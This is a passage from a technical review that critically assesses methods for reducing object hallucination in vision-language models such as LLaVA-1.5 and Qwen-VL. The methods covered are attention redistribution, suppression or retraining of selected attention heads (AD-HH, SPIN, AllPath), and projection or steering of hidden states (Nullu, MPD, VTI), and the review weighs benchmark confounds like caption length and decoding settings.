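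The headline figure of 9.4 points is less informative because it comes from nucleus sampling. BRACS lowered CHAIRs from 56.6% to 47.2% in that setting, but the unchanged model scores about the same with greedy decoding (47.8%) and has higher recall. On POPE's adversarial split, BRACS improved accuracy by 0.1 points. It intervenes often, with the correction active in about 84% of the steered layers on those questions. Jana and colleagues still found that correcting at every step was worse, and in one caption it added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light.

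A more basic limitation is that both methods were tested on models from 2023: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and early Qwen-VL models. Jana and colleagues note that newer models may need a different choice of layers.

### Attention and "yes" answers

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, proposed that the problem comes from the input that precedes the image, which consists of a fixed system message and a marker for the start of the sequence. These tokens contain no information about the picture, but earlier studies found that they often receive more than 70% of the attention. Chan and colleagues suggest that this leaves too little attention for both the image and the question, and that the model then defaults to answering "yes".

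They tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the last eight layers, they set the attention to the system tokens to zero and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to the attention each already had. For example, if the system tokens have 70% of the attention, the image 10% and the question 20%, the image ends up with 33% and the question with 67%.

On HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions, charts and similar images, the correct answer is "yes" 42% of the time. The unchanged model said "yes" to 90% of the questions, as did the model with PAI. The redistribution lowered this to 60% and raised accuracy from 45.6% to 53.3%. Giving all of the freed attention to the question worked better, with 39% "yes" answers and 58.0% accuracy. Giving it all to the image resulted in 66% "yes" answers and 51.5% accuracy. These results suggest that the image is not the only part of the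 input that gets too little attention.

But they don't show that the model uses the image better. The redistribution made the model answer "no" more often on every benchmark, including those where the model was not biased towards "yes". On MME, a general benchmark where half the correct answers are "yes", the unchanged model said "yes" 42% of the time. The redistribution cut this to 29%, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. On POPE, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial split, where the unchanged model had said "yes" too often. It fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random split, where the unchanged model had not.

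Chan and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because attention to the system tokens encourages a coarse impression of the image, which is enough for many MME questions but not for those that depend on fine detail. A simpler explanation is a general shift towards answering "no", which would produce the same pattern.

Two further results favour the simpler explanation. Winoground tests whether a model can match images to captions that differ only in word order, and Chan and colleagues measured how often the model answered both questions in a pair correctly. The redistribution raised this from 7.4% to 19.5%, but tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%. Accuracy also barely changed (68.9% to 69.3%) on another benchmark when the model had to choose between options A and B, so that a bias towards "yes" could not affect its answers.

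The effect also depends on the model. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, redistributing attention brought no consistent gain and often increased the bias towards "yes". On Qwen2-VL-7B, it never improved accuracy by more than 0.5%. That model, released in 2024, is the newest on which any of these studies tried an attention fix. Chan and colleagues suspect that Qwen2-VL allocates its attention more efficiently because its developers trained the vision encoder and the language model together.

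## Retraining or suppressing selected attention heads

PAI and similar fixes change every attention head in a layer in the same way. But LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and perhaps only some of them make the model more likely to mention objects that aren't in the image. If researchers could find those heads, they could retrain or weaken them and leave the others alone.

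### Locating "hallucination heads"

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, searched for such heads by ablation, which means switching off one part of a network and measuring what changes. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 1,500 COCO images and marked each object in the captions as real or hallucinated. Then they set the output of one component c to zero and calculated how much less probable the hallucinated words became:

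influence(c) = average of [p(word) with c − p(word) without c], over all hallucinated words

Whole attention modules had about 3.5 times as much influence as feed-forward networks, so Yang and colleagues went on to test individual heads. (A later section covers fixes that scale down whole modules.)

A head may have a large influence on hallucinated words just because it helps the model name objects of any kind. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted the head's influence on words for real objects. If switching off a head lowers the probability of the hallucinated word "frisbee" from 0.30 to 0.22 and that of the correct word "dog" from 0.60 to 0.58, its contrastive score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. If both words lose 0.08, the score is zero. Deactivating the 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores lowered CHAIRs from 51.8% to 29.6%, but choosing the 20 heads without the subtraction lowered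 it only to 41.8%.

The top 20 "hallucination heads" are mostly in the middle and deeper layers. They give text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the heads with the lowest contrastive scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that the heads inherited this bias from Vicuna, LLaVA's language model. The attention pattern of the top hallucination head closely resembles that of the same head in Vicuna, and the top few heads changed slowly when the researchers repeated LLaVA's visual training. However, one head in layer 31 also relies heavily on text but has no particular effect on hallucination, so a bias toward text is not enough to identify a hallucination head.

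Yang and colleagues built two fixes on this analysis. The first, AD-HH, works during decoding. At each step, it adds up the attention that each of the 20 heads gives to text, and if the total exceeds 0.4, it sets that head's attention to text to zero. The second, TF-HH, fine-tunes 30 heads and the model's output layer for 200 steps, with this loss:

loss = Σ [−log p(correct token) + λ·Σ log(text attention of head h)], with λ = 2

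The outer sum runs over the tokens of a training answer, and the inner sum runs over the 30 heads. The first term preserves the model's ability to write, and the second penalizes attention to text.

On 500 COCO images with a cap of 128 tokens, AD-HH lowered CHAIRs from 51.8% to 29.6% and CHAIRi from 13.3% to 8.0%, which the paper reports as a reduction of up to 1.7 times. TF-HH lowered them to 35.0% and 8.7%. The baseline and both fixes used greedy decoding, so the decoding rule does not explain the gain.

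Training alone does not explain the improvement either. CHAIRs was 54.4% when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 30 random heads and 56.3% when they fine-tuned all the parameters, both slightly worse than the unchanged model's score.

The CHAIR comparison doesn't include object recall or caption length, but Yang and colleagues did have three people rate how fluent and descriptive the captions were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating went from 3.99 to 3.85 with AD-HH and to 4.01 with TF-HH. Captions that had lost much of their content would probably have scored lower, but these ratings don't measure how many real objects the captions left out.

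The gains were smaller on models that already hallucinated less. AD-HH lowered CHAIRs from 28.4% to 22.6% on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and from 23.2% to 20.4% on LLaVA-1.6-34B. With only 500 captions, the second difference could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues counted the heads whose contrastive score exceeded a quarter of the model's highest score, and found 42 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA but only 10 in the 34-billion-parameter one. The larger model also differs in its language model, training data and image resolution, so size may not explain the difference in head counts.

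### From 1,024 heads to 32

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) combined training and decoding in one method and tested more of the alternative explanations. They also used LLaVA-1.5-7B and selected heads in two stages.

The researchers first generated captions for 200 COCO images and recorded how much attention each of the 1,024 heads gave the image at every object word. They ranked the heads by how far this attention dropped at hallucinated words compared with real ones. Because such a drop is only a correlation, they then ablated heads one at a time, both from the resulting shortlist and from outside it, and measured the change in the log probability of the hallucinated words. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effect, which are spread over 19 layers.

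The ablation stage measures only the effect on hallucinated words. It lacks the subtraction that made a large difference for Yang and colleagues, so some of the 32 heads may help the model name objects in general. Changing those heads would make the model omit real objects as well as hallucinated ones.

Sandhu and colleagues changed the heads with a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

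new W = W + (α/r)·B·A, with r = 8 and α = 16

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. Sandhu and colleagues applied the adapter to the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, and blocked updates outside the slices that belong to the 32 heads.

They trained the adapter for three epochs on pairs of captions for the same image. In each pair, a person had written the preferred caption for COCO, and LLaVA had generated the rejected one, which contained a hallucination. The training method, in the style of direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred caption more probable relative to the rejected one.

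But COCO's human captions are also shorter than LLaVA's, usually a single short sentence rather than a paragraph. The adapter can therefore satisfy the training objective by making captions shorter, without learning anything about which objects are present. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

### The grounding penalty

The decoding part of the method uses the same 32 heads as a warning signal. At each step, it calculates the average share of attention that they give to the image:

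g = average over the 32 heads of (attention to image tokens / attention to all tokens)

If g is below a threshold θ, the method lowers the logits of all words on a list of COCO objects:

new logit = old logit + λ·min(0, g − θ), with θ = 0.08 and λ = 10

If the heads give 3% of their attention to the image, for example, every object word loses 10 × (0.08 − 0.03) = 0.5. The penalty is at most 0.8, which roughly halves the odds of an object word against other words. Because the penalty is the same for every object on the list, it doesn't change their probabilities relative to each other. If "dog" was more probable than "frisbee" before, it still is, by the same ratio. The penalty can therefore make the model less likely to name an object at a given moment, but it can't help the model choose the right one.

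Sandhu and colleagues tested each part separately and both together on 400 COCO images that they had not used before.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% | 15.6% | 61.1 |
| Penalty only | 31.0% | 14.1% | 62.1 |
| Adapter only | 26.5% | 10.4% | 27.6 |
| Adapter and penalty | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |

The full method lowered CHAIRs by 14 points, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). But captions became half as long, and object recall fell from 78% to 70%. In one kitchen scene, the caption still mentioned the refrigerator and the sink and no longer mentioned an oven that was not there, but it was shorter and less fluent.

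The penalty on its own left caption length unchanged. Its effect on CHAIRi was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and its six-point effect on CHAIRs shrank to one or two points when Sandhu and colleagues repeated the test with caps of 64 and 128 tokens. Most of the method's gain comes from the adapter, which also shortens captions.

### What the random heads show

To test whether the choice of heads matters, Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter on 32 other heads, drawn at random but with the same number from each layer. They used the same training pairs and settings. On a separate set of 200 images, CHAIRs was 40.0% with the random heads, about the same as for the unchanged model, and 10.0% with the selected heads. CHAIRi was 13.1% and 5.4%, respectively.

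This is good evidence that the selected heads have more influence on captions than the random ones. It rules out that training any 32 heads on these pairs would have the same result. It does not show that the selected heads cause hallucination, because the training pairs also reward brevity. Perhaps the selected heads are just the ones through which the model can learn to stop early. Caption lengths from this test would help decide between the two explanations, but the comparison covers only CHAIR scores.

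The 10.0% figure is also hard to reconcile with the main test, where the adapter for the selected heads scored 26.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference is unlikely to come from using a different sample of images. The 200 images weren't easier for the unchanged model either. Some setting must have differed between the two tests, and the 30-point gap between selected and random heads is probably larger than it would have been in the main test.

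The control also relies on a single random draw. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) measured how much the effects of random sets of heads vary in Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that the variation depends on the intervention. When they steered 100 heads towards one part of an image, the results for random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 on a scale where zero means no effect, and none of their selected sets did better than random sets from the same layers. When they instead blocked heads from attending to the image, 250 random sets had almost no effect, and the two best selected sets differed from them by 17 to 19 standard deviations. A single random draw would therefore be nearly useless as a control for steering, though sufficient for blocking. Nobody has published the corresponding spread for fine-tuned heads, but Yang and colleagues' single draw also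 had no benefit, which makes a fluke less likely.

Kadir and Sonntag's other main finding is that the heads selected depend on which tokens researchers read attention from. Switching between the question, the last token of the prompt and the answer typically left only 49 of the top 100 heads the same. The 32 heads of Sandhu and colleagues are therefore one of several sets that a reasonable search could have returned.

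### Equal caps, unequal captions

Sandhu and colleagues also ran all their methods with caps of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. The table compares the unchanged model with the full method.

| Cap | Unchanged: CHAIRs | Words | Full method: CHAIRs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 28.0% | 49.5 | 21.5% | 27.9 |
| 80 tokens | 36.5% | 60.8 | 23.0% | 29.6 |
| 128 tokens | 51.3% | 84.2 | 21.5% | 43.7 |

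The relative reduction grows from 23% with a 64-token cap to 58% with a 128-token cap. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that the cap does not account for all of the gain. This is correct in a narrow sense, since the full method still does better when the cap cuts off the unchanged model's captions.

But a length cap does not make the descriptions equally long, because the full method usually stops well before the cap while the unchanged model keeps writing until the cap cuts it off. The reduction in hallucination grows with the cap mainly because a higher cap lets the unchanged model reach the later parts of its description, where hallucinations are most frequent.

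The outputs closest in length come from different token caps. With a cap of 128 tokens, the full method writes 43.7 words and has a CHAIRs of 21.5%. With a cap of 64, the unchanged model writes 49.5 words and has a CHAIRs of 28.0%. The gap in CHAIRs between these two is 6.5 points instead of 30. The gap in CHAIRi is 1.5 points (9.2% against 10.7%), well within the margin of error.

Even this comparison favours the full method by six words. Across the three caps, the unchanged model's CHAIRs falls by about 0.7 points for each word removed. If that trend continued, the unchanged model would reach 21.5% at around 40 words. This extrapolation is rough, and captions cut this short might name fewer real objects than the full method's captions do. Sandhu and colleagues call a length-matched evaluation with human ratings the most important missing control. They also list two missing baselines that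 would test whether focusing on selected heads helps: an adapter for all heads, and ordinary DPO training at matched length.

The three runs seem to have differed in more than the token cap. With greedy decoding, a higher cap can only add words to the end of a caption, so the share of captions with a hallucinated object can't fall. But for the adapter alone, it fell from 26.5% at 80 tokens to 22.3% at 128. The method's stability across caps is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

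### SPIN: suppressing heads during decoding

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression* (Sarkar, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPIN, which requires no training and chooses which heads to suppress anew for every token. In each layer, SPIN adds up each head's raw attention scores (before the softmax) for the image tokens. It leaves the heads with the highest totals unchanged and multiplies the output of the others by a factor α close to zero. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it suppresses about 5% of the heads, or one or two per layer.

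The paper's main claim is a reduction in hallucination of up to 2.7 times. The table below shows the results behind this figure. F1 and estimated object recall mean the same as in the PAI table.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy decoding | CHAIRs | F1 | Estimated object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.4% | 77.8 | 70% |
| SPIN, α = 0.08 | 26.4% | 77.6 | 67% |
| SPIN, α = 0.01 | 16.6% | 74.6 | 62% |
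| SPIN, α = 0 | 17.4% | 74.6 | 62% |
| SPIN, α = 0, sparing the first three layers | 42.0% | 78.2 | 70% |

Estimated recall fell by about eight points with the 2.7-fold reduction. The milder setting looks much better, lowering CHAIRs by 18 points and recall by about three. On Qwen-VL, SPIN lowered CHAIRs from 46.2% to 29.6% while F1 rose from 76.5 to 78.0, so leaving out objects can't explain the drop in CHAIRs. Captions may still have become poorer in other respects. When Sarkar and colleagues had GPT-4o grade captions from 1 to 10, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy score rose from 6.50 to 7.19, but its detail score fell from 6.83 to 6.12.

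The last two rows of the table raise doubts about the explanation for SPIN's effect. Almost all of the effect disappears when SPIN leaves the first three layers alone, although Yang and colleagues found their hallucination heads in the middle and deeper layers. When Sarkar and colleagues ranked heads by their attention scores for all tokens, text included, CHAIRs was 17.6%, practically the same as the 17.4% with image tokens alone. SPIN may therefore be suppressing heads whose raw scores are low in general, rather than heads that neglect the image in favour of text. A head that attends strongly to the image is also not necessarily useful. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped the 100 heads with the most image attention in Qwen3-VL-8B from attending to the image, the model's answers hardly changed.

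SPIN also needs different settings for each model. Sarkar and colleagues suppress 5% of the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 30% in Qwen-VL and 40% or more in Shikra. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, CHAIRs falls from 45.8% to 29.6% as the share of suppressed heads rises from 5% to 10%, then goes back up to 41.6% at 15%. On MiniGPT-4, SPIN caused the model to repeat itself, making captions almost four times as long, until the researchers added a repetition penalty. SPIN helped less under nucleus sampling, where LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE fell slightly, from 83.0% to 82.5%. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SPIN lowered CHAIRs from 34.8% to 28.6% but also lowered F1 from 75.7 to 74.0.

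SPIN hardly worked in the test by Sandhu and colleagues. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs rose from 28.0% to 30.3% with a cap of 64 tokens, stayed level at 80 tokens (36.5% and 36.8%), and fell from 51.3% to 47.5% at 128. CHAIRi did not improve at any of the three caps. VCD, a contrastive decoding method covered later, did no better. SPIN's results depend heavily on α and on the first three layers, so a modest difference in settings or code could explain the discrepancy. Sandhu and colleagues caution against treating their comparison as a general verdict on SPIN. Still, users can't count on the gain, since it disappeared on the same model with a similar prompt.

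### Different heads for different questions

Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Intervene-All-Paths*, found that AD-HH, which changes a fixed set of heads, reduces hallucination in captions but doesn't help with every kind of question. When they reran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered CHAIRs from 52.2% to 33.2%, which confirms most of the gain Yang and colleagues reported on captions. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial split was 80.9% with and without it. This suggests that the heads AD-HH changes don't cause every kind of hallucination.

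Qian and colleagues explain this by the route that visual information takes through the model. When they blocked the answer from attending to the image, visual information could reach it only through the question. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE fell by less than two points, but its captions got much worse, with CHAIRi rising from 14.6% to 32.4%. When they instead blocked the question from attending to the image, accuracy on POPE fell to around 50%, which is chance. For yes/no questions, the model therefore gathers the visual evidence while it processes the question, and a fix that changes only how the answer attends to the image acts after that has happened. Kadir and Sonntag observed something similar in Qwen3-VL-8B with multiple-choice questions. Blocking their selected heads at the question and the answer options did as much damage as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them at the last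 token did no damage.

Qian and colleagues identified the important heads using two scores that need only one run of the model per example, whereas ablation needs a run for every head. The text-to-text score measures how much adding a head's output to the hidden state raises the log probability of correct words compared with hallucinated ones. The image-to-text score is a head's attention to the right region when an object is present, minus its attention to the whole image when the object is absent.

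The ranking of heads by text-to-text score depends heavily on the format of the question. Rankings from two POPE splits had a correlation of 0.82, and a version of POPE with images from another dataset gave 0.84. But when Qian and colleagues turned the same material into multiple-choice questions, the correlation fell to 0.12. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation was 0.05 for multiple-choice questions and −0.01 for captions. Many of these heads may therefore be involved more in answering in a certain format than in perceiving objects.

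Their fix, AllPath, uses a separate set of heads for each format. It switches off the heads with the lowest text-to-text scores and doubles the output of those with the highest scores of either kind. For yes/no questions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it switches off 20 heads and doubles the output of up to 30.

On captions, AllPath lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs from 52.2% to 26.6%. The Qwen-VL-Chat results are more informative because they include F1 and caption length. CHAIRs fell from 43.4% to 34.2%, while F1 rose from 76.4 to 77.2 and average length fell only from 98.1 to 91.0, so the reduction does not come from much shorter captions or from leaving out objects. But the ablations vary only the number of heads and the scaling factors, so they don't show how well changing randomly chosen heads would work.

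In the same test, PAI lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's CHAIRs to 17.2% by cutting the output length to 36.8, and F1 fell to 70.1. Sarkar and colleagues used different settings for PAI on Qwen-VL and found almost no effect (46.2% to 45.0%). On LLaVA-1.5-7B, both groups reproduced PAI's large drop in CHAIRs, to 28.8% and 27.2%, which the two reruns described in the previous section did not. The size of PAI's effect evidently depends on details of the set-up.

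AllPath raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE's adversarial split from 80.9% to 82.8%. But Qian and colleagues generated the answers by random sampling in this test and, as with CAI, switching to greedy decoding alone might bring as large a gain.

Qian and colleagues also tested AllPath on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72B, and report consistent improvements. Their accuracy and F1 scores make it possible to work out what changed. Because half of POPE's questions are about present objects, the share of each kind of question that the model answers with "yes" follows from the two scores:

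"yes" for present objects = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

"yes" for absent objects = "yes" for present objects + 1 − 2 × accuracy

| Model and split | Accuracy | "Yes" for present objects | "Yes" for absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, random | 87.6% → 90.6% | 76% → 85% | 1% → 3% |
| 7B, popular | 86.6% → 88.6% | 77% → 84% | 3% → 7% |
| 7B, adversarial | 85.5% → 86.6% | 76% → 84% | 5% → 11% |
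| 72B, random | 87.7% → 90.7% | 77% → 86% | 1% → 4% |
| 72B, popular | 86.6% → 88.5% | 77% → 85% | 3% → 8% |
| 72B, adversarial | 85.6% → 85.7% | 76% → 86% | 5% → 14% |

The unchanged Qwen2.5-VL models rarely answer "yes" about absent objects, but they miss almost a quarter of the objects that are present. AllPath makes both models answer "yes" more often. This raises their POPE accuracy because they recognize more of the present objects, but it also increases object hallucination, with "yes" answers about absent objects becoming two to four times as frequent. On the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same calculation for the adversarial split shows small improvements in both recognizing present objects and rejecting absent ones.

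## Removing a hallucination direction from weights or activations

Other researchers have looked for the source of hallucination in a model's hidden states rather than in particular attention heads. They give the model an image with a true description, then the same image with a false one, and compare the hidden states. If the states differ in the same way across many images, the directions of that difference may represent hallucination. Removing those directions should then make the model hallucinate less.

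### Projection and steering in two dimensions

Hidden states in LLaVA-1.5-7B have 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show how the removal works. Suppose the hidden state is t = (1.4, 0.2) for the true description and h = (2.6, 1.8) for the false one. The difference h − t is (1.2, 1.6). Dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

Orthogonal projection removes the part of a state x that lies along v:

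projected x = x − (v·x)·v

For the false description, v·h = 3, so the result is (2.6, 1.8) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For the true description, v·t = 1, and the result is also (0.8, −0.6). Projection therefore makes the two states identical rather than turning the false one into the true one, and it also deletes anything else the model represents along v.

Steering adds the same vector to every state. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) moves h to (1.4, 0.2), which is t. But it also moves t, which needed no correction, to (0.2, −1.4), as far from the truth as h was but in the opposite direction.

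Projection amounts to multiplying by the matrix I − v·vᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Researchers can multiply this matrix into the model's weights once, so the edited model needs no extra computation when it runs.

### Nullu: editing the weights

*Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses projection to remove directions it calls the "HalluSpace". Its pairs come from an existing dataset in which GPT-3.5 rewrote accurate descriptions, replacing real objects with ones a model would be likely to hallucinate. At each layer, the method averages the hidden states over all tokens of each description, then subtracts the true description's average from the false one's. The differences for N pairs form the N rows of a matrix E.

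Singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in E. The first is the unit vector v that makes ‖E·v‖² as large as possible, meaning that the differences are largest along it. Each further direction does the same among those at right angles to the earlier ones. Nullu collects the first k directions as the columns of a matrix V and edits the weights W of the feed-forward network:

new W = (I − V·Vᵀ)·W

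It makes this edit in layers 16 to 32, with k = 4 for LLaVA-1.5 and k = 8 for MiniGPT-4. For mPLUG-Owl2, k is 32 on CHAIR and 16 on POPE.

The edit removes less than the phrase "projecting away hallucinated features" suggests. In the paper's derivation, the feed-forward network turns an input x into x·W, so after the edit, the part of x that lies along V no longer affects the network's output. But each layer adds that output to the old hidden state, which still contains the part along V, so attention heads and the output matrix can still use it.

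The table compares each model with and without Nullu, using the same decoding method for both versions (beam search for the first two models, greedy decoding for mPLUG-Owl2). CHAIRs is measured on captions of up to 64 tokens. The other two columns come from OPOPE, a test that takes the objects from POPE's questions and checks whether captions of up to 256 tokens mention them. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and recall, averaged over the three splits.

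| Model | CHAIRs | Present objects mentioned | Absent objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 19.5% → 15.2% | 64.2% → 63.6% | 5.4% → 4.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.1% → 21.4% | 45.9% → 45.8% | 2.6% → 2.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9% → 15.6% | 60.3% → 61.6% | 7.2% → 4.7% |

With Nullu, captions mention about as many of the objects in the image as they did before the edit, so omission does not explain the drop in hallucination. This is better evidence than most attention fixes have. But the gain on LLaVA-1.5 is small in the longer captions, and the 15.2% CHAIRs is the best result from a search in which Yang and colleagues used CHAIR itself to compare settings. With k = 8 instead of 4, CHAIRs was 17.8%.

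On POPE, Nullu raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the random split from 64.3% to 77.2%. The unchanged model answered "yes" for 97% of the present objects and 68% of the absent ones, and Nullu lowered these shares to 79% and 24%. Much of the gain could therefore come from correcting a bias towards "yes". For LLaVA-1.5, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

Yang and colleagues also checked for side effects on all 14 tasks of MME, where LLaVA-1.5's perception total rose from 1,246 to 1,331 and its cognition total from 321 to 351. More than half of the perception gain came from reading text in images, which has no obvious connection to hallucinated objects.

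Yang and colleagues passed the removed directions through the output matrix to find out what they represent. Many of the resulting words describe layout, such as "background", "left", "nearby" and "another". Yang and colleagues attribute these words to the language prior, because the model also uses them often when it describes a distorted image. The words could equally reflect a style of description. A model that writes fewer sentences like "another chair stands in the background" has fewer chances to invent a chair. The stable recall is evidence against a large loss of content, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

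Yang and colleagues' direct test of the HalluSpace is circular. For 100 captions that Nullu had corrected, they computed how the edit changed the hidden states. The component of these changes in the HalluSpace was about ten times as large as that of random vectors. But Nullu works by removing components in the HalluSpace, so its changes would have a large component there whether or not the space had anything to do with hallucination.

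### Editing only selected weights

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* that methods like Nullu damage a model in two ways. They say that subtracting true from false states leaves ordinary meaning mixed in with the hallucination, and that editing whole weight matrices changes far more than necessary. Their method, MPD, is designed to solve both problems.

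MPD first applies singular value decomposition to the hidden states of the true descriptions and keeps 2,500 components, which define a projection P. Whatever P does not capture in the states X of the false descriptions counts as hallucination:

R = (I − P)·X

MPD then compares each row w of a layer's weight matrix with the rows of R. It selects the 6,000 weight rows with the highest average cosine similarity and projects only those:

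new w = (I − Rᵀ·(R·Rᵀ)⁻¹·R)·w

The researchers can't have used exactly the formula they published for P. That formula uses the left singular vectors, which describe patterns across the examples instead of across the dimensions of the hidden state. With 500 pairs, the smallest number they tested, P would normally equal the identity matrix and R would be zero, yet they report a clear gain.

With captions of up to 64 tokens, MPD's CHAIRs is 12.8% on LLaVA-1.5, 19.4% on MiniGPT-4 and 14.0% on mPLUG-Owl2, about two points lower than Nullu's on each model. The greedy baselines are identical to those published for Nullu, but MPD uses beam search, so the Nullu paper's beam-search baselines of 19.5%, 30.1% and 20.3% are a fairer comparison.

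Results on other benchmarks are much weaker. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to questions about images on a scale from 0 to 6. MMMU contains questions from many academic disciplines, and MathVision contains math problems with diagrams.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unchanged | Nullu | MPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER: answers with a hallucination (Hal) | 26.4% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
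| AMBER: objects covered (Cover) | 50.5% | 49.0% | 51.2% |
| MMHal-Bench score | 2.26 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| MMMU | 35.7% | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| MathVision | 10.1% | 10.3% | 11.0% |

On AMBER, neither method had a clear effect on LLaVA-1.5. MPD's improvement of 1.3 points is about one standard error on AMBER's 1,004 images. MPD did much better on MiniGPT-4, where Hal fell from 69.2% to 45.7% and Cover fell only from 65.2% to 63.2%. Nullu slightly raised MiniGPT-4's Hal, to 70.1%.

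The evidence only partly supports the title's claim that performance does not degrade. MMMU and MathVision show no loss, but Zhu and colleagues ran them only on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 24 images with open-ended questions, GPT-4V rated all three edited models as more accurate and more detailed than the originals. Zhu and colleagues used only the four MME tasks most closely related to hallucination, so the MME results provide little evidence about other abilities.

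The MMHal-Bench results contradict the claim. With MPD, LLaVA-1.5's score fell by almost a third to 1.57, the lowest of the methods compared, although the paper's text lists it among the highest. MiniGPT-4's score rose slightly, but its share of hallucinated answers also rose, from 71% to 79%.

According to the abstract, MPD retains 97.4% of general ability on LLaVA-Bench and MME, which would be a small loss. However, the reported LLaVA-Bench scores all went up. The 97.4% figure matches the ratio of LLaVA-1.5's BLEU score with MPD (15.31) to its score without MPD (15.72). BLEU measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, not general ability.

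Some of the published numbers also contain errors. On HallusionBench, the rows for edited versions of mPLUG-Owl2 repeat the results for MiniGPT-4 exactly. On POPE's random split, the precision and recall for the unedited LLaVA-1.5 imply an accuracy of 85.0%, but the paper gives 87.98%. Small differences between methods in these results are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

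Nullu slightly raised LLaVA-1.5's scores on MMMU and MathVision in the same tests, so the premise that it harms general ability is also doubtful. There is also no evidence that MPD's selection of weights matters. When Zhu and colleagues varied the number of rows from 1,000 to 8,000, CHAIRs stayed between 13.1% and 14.5%, but they did not try randomly chosen rows.

### VTI: steering while the model runs

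*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adds fixed vectors to the hidden states during inference, without changing the weights. Its method, VTI (Visual and Textual Intervention), computes one set of vectors for the language model and another for the vision encoder, using just 50 examples.

For the language model, VTI takes the hidden state at the last token of a true caption and subtracts the state for a version that a GPT model had altered to include hallucinations. The main direction of these differences, d, points from false to true. While the model writes, VTI adds it at every layer:

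new hidden state = old hidden state + β·d

Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to an image greatly changes about 15% of the vision encoder's features. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, but it is slow and loses detail. VTI therefore measures how averaging shifts the features of the 50 example images and adds the main direction of that shift, multiplied by a strength α, to the features of every new image.

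To calculate this shift, VTI averages over 50 masked copies of each image. Each copy hides 99% of the patches, which leaves about six of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visible. The resulting direction may therefore point from a normal image towards an almost blank one, and it is unclear why that should stabilize the encoder's features.

In the original tests, VTI worked well on captions of up to 512 tokens. On LLaVA-1.5, the visual vectors alone lowered CHAIRs from 51.0% to 43.2%, the textual vectors alone lowered it to 41.0%, and both together lowered it to 35.8%. Liu and colleagues also report recall and caption length, and for this benchmark they chose intervention strengths that kept captions about as long as before. Recall rose from 75.2% to 76.8%, so the model did not reduce hallucination by leaving out objects.

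*Beyond Visual Enhancement* (Ma, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reran VTI on LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models. The table shows results with beam search, which was also the default in the original tests.

| Test | CHAIRs | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 51.0% → 35.8% | 75.2% → 76.8% | 102 → 94 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, rerun | 55.2% → 48.8% | 80.3% → 79.6% | 104 → 98 |
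| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rerun | 45.1% → 41.8% | 73.4% → 72.5% | 367 → 359 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rerun | 50.0% → 46.0% | 75.2% → 68.6% | 234 → 357 |

The gain on LLaVA-1.5 shrank from 15 points to 6, and was under 3 points with greedy decoding. On Qwen3.5-9B, VTI made answers about 50% longer but cut recall, the share of objects in the image that the answers named, by almost seven points. General ability also declined. With greedy decoding, the total MME score fell from 2,204 to 1,995 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 2,393 to 2,224 on Qwen3.5-9B.

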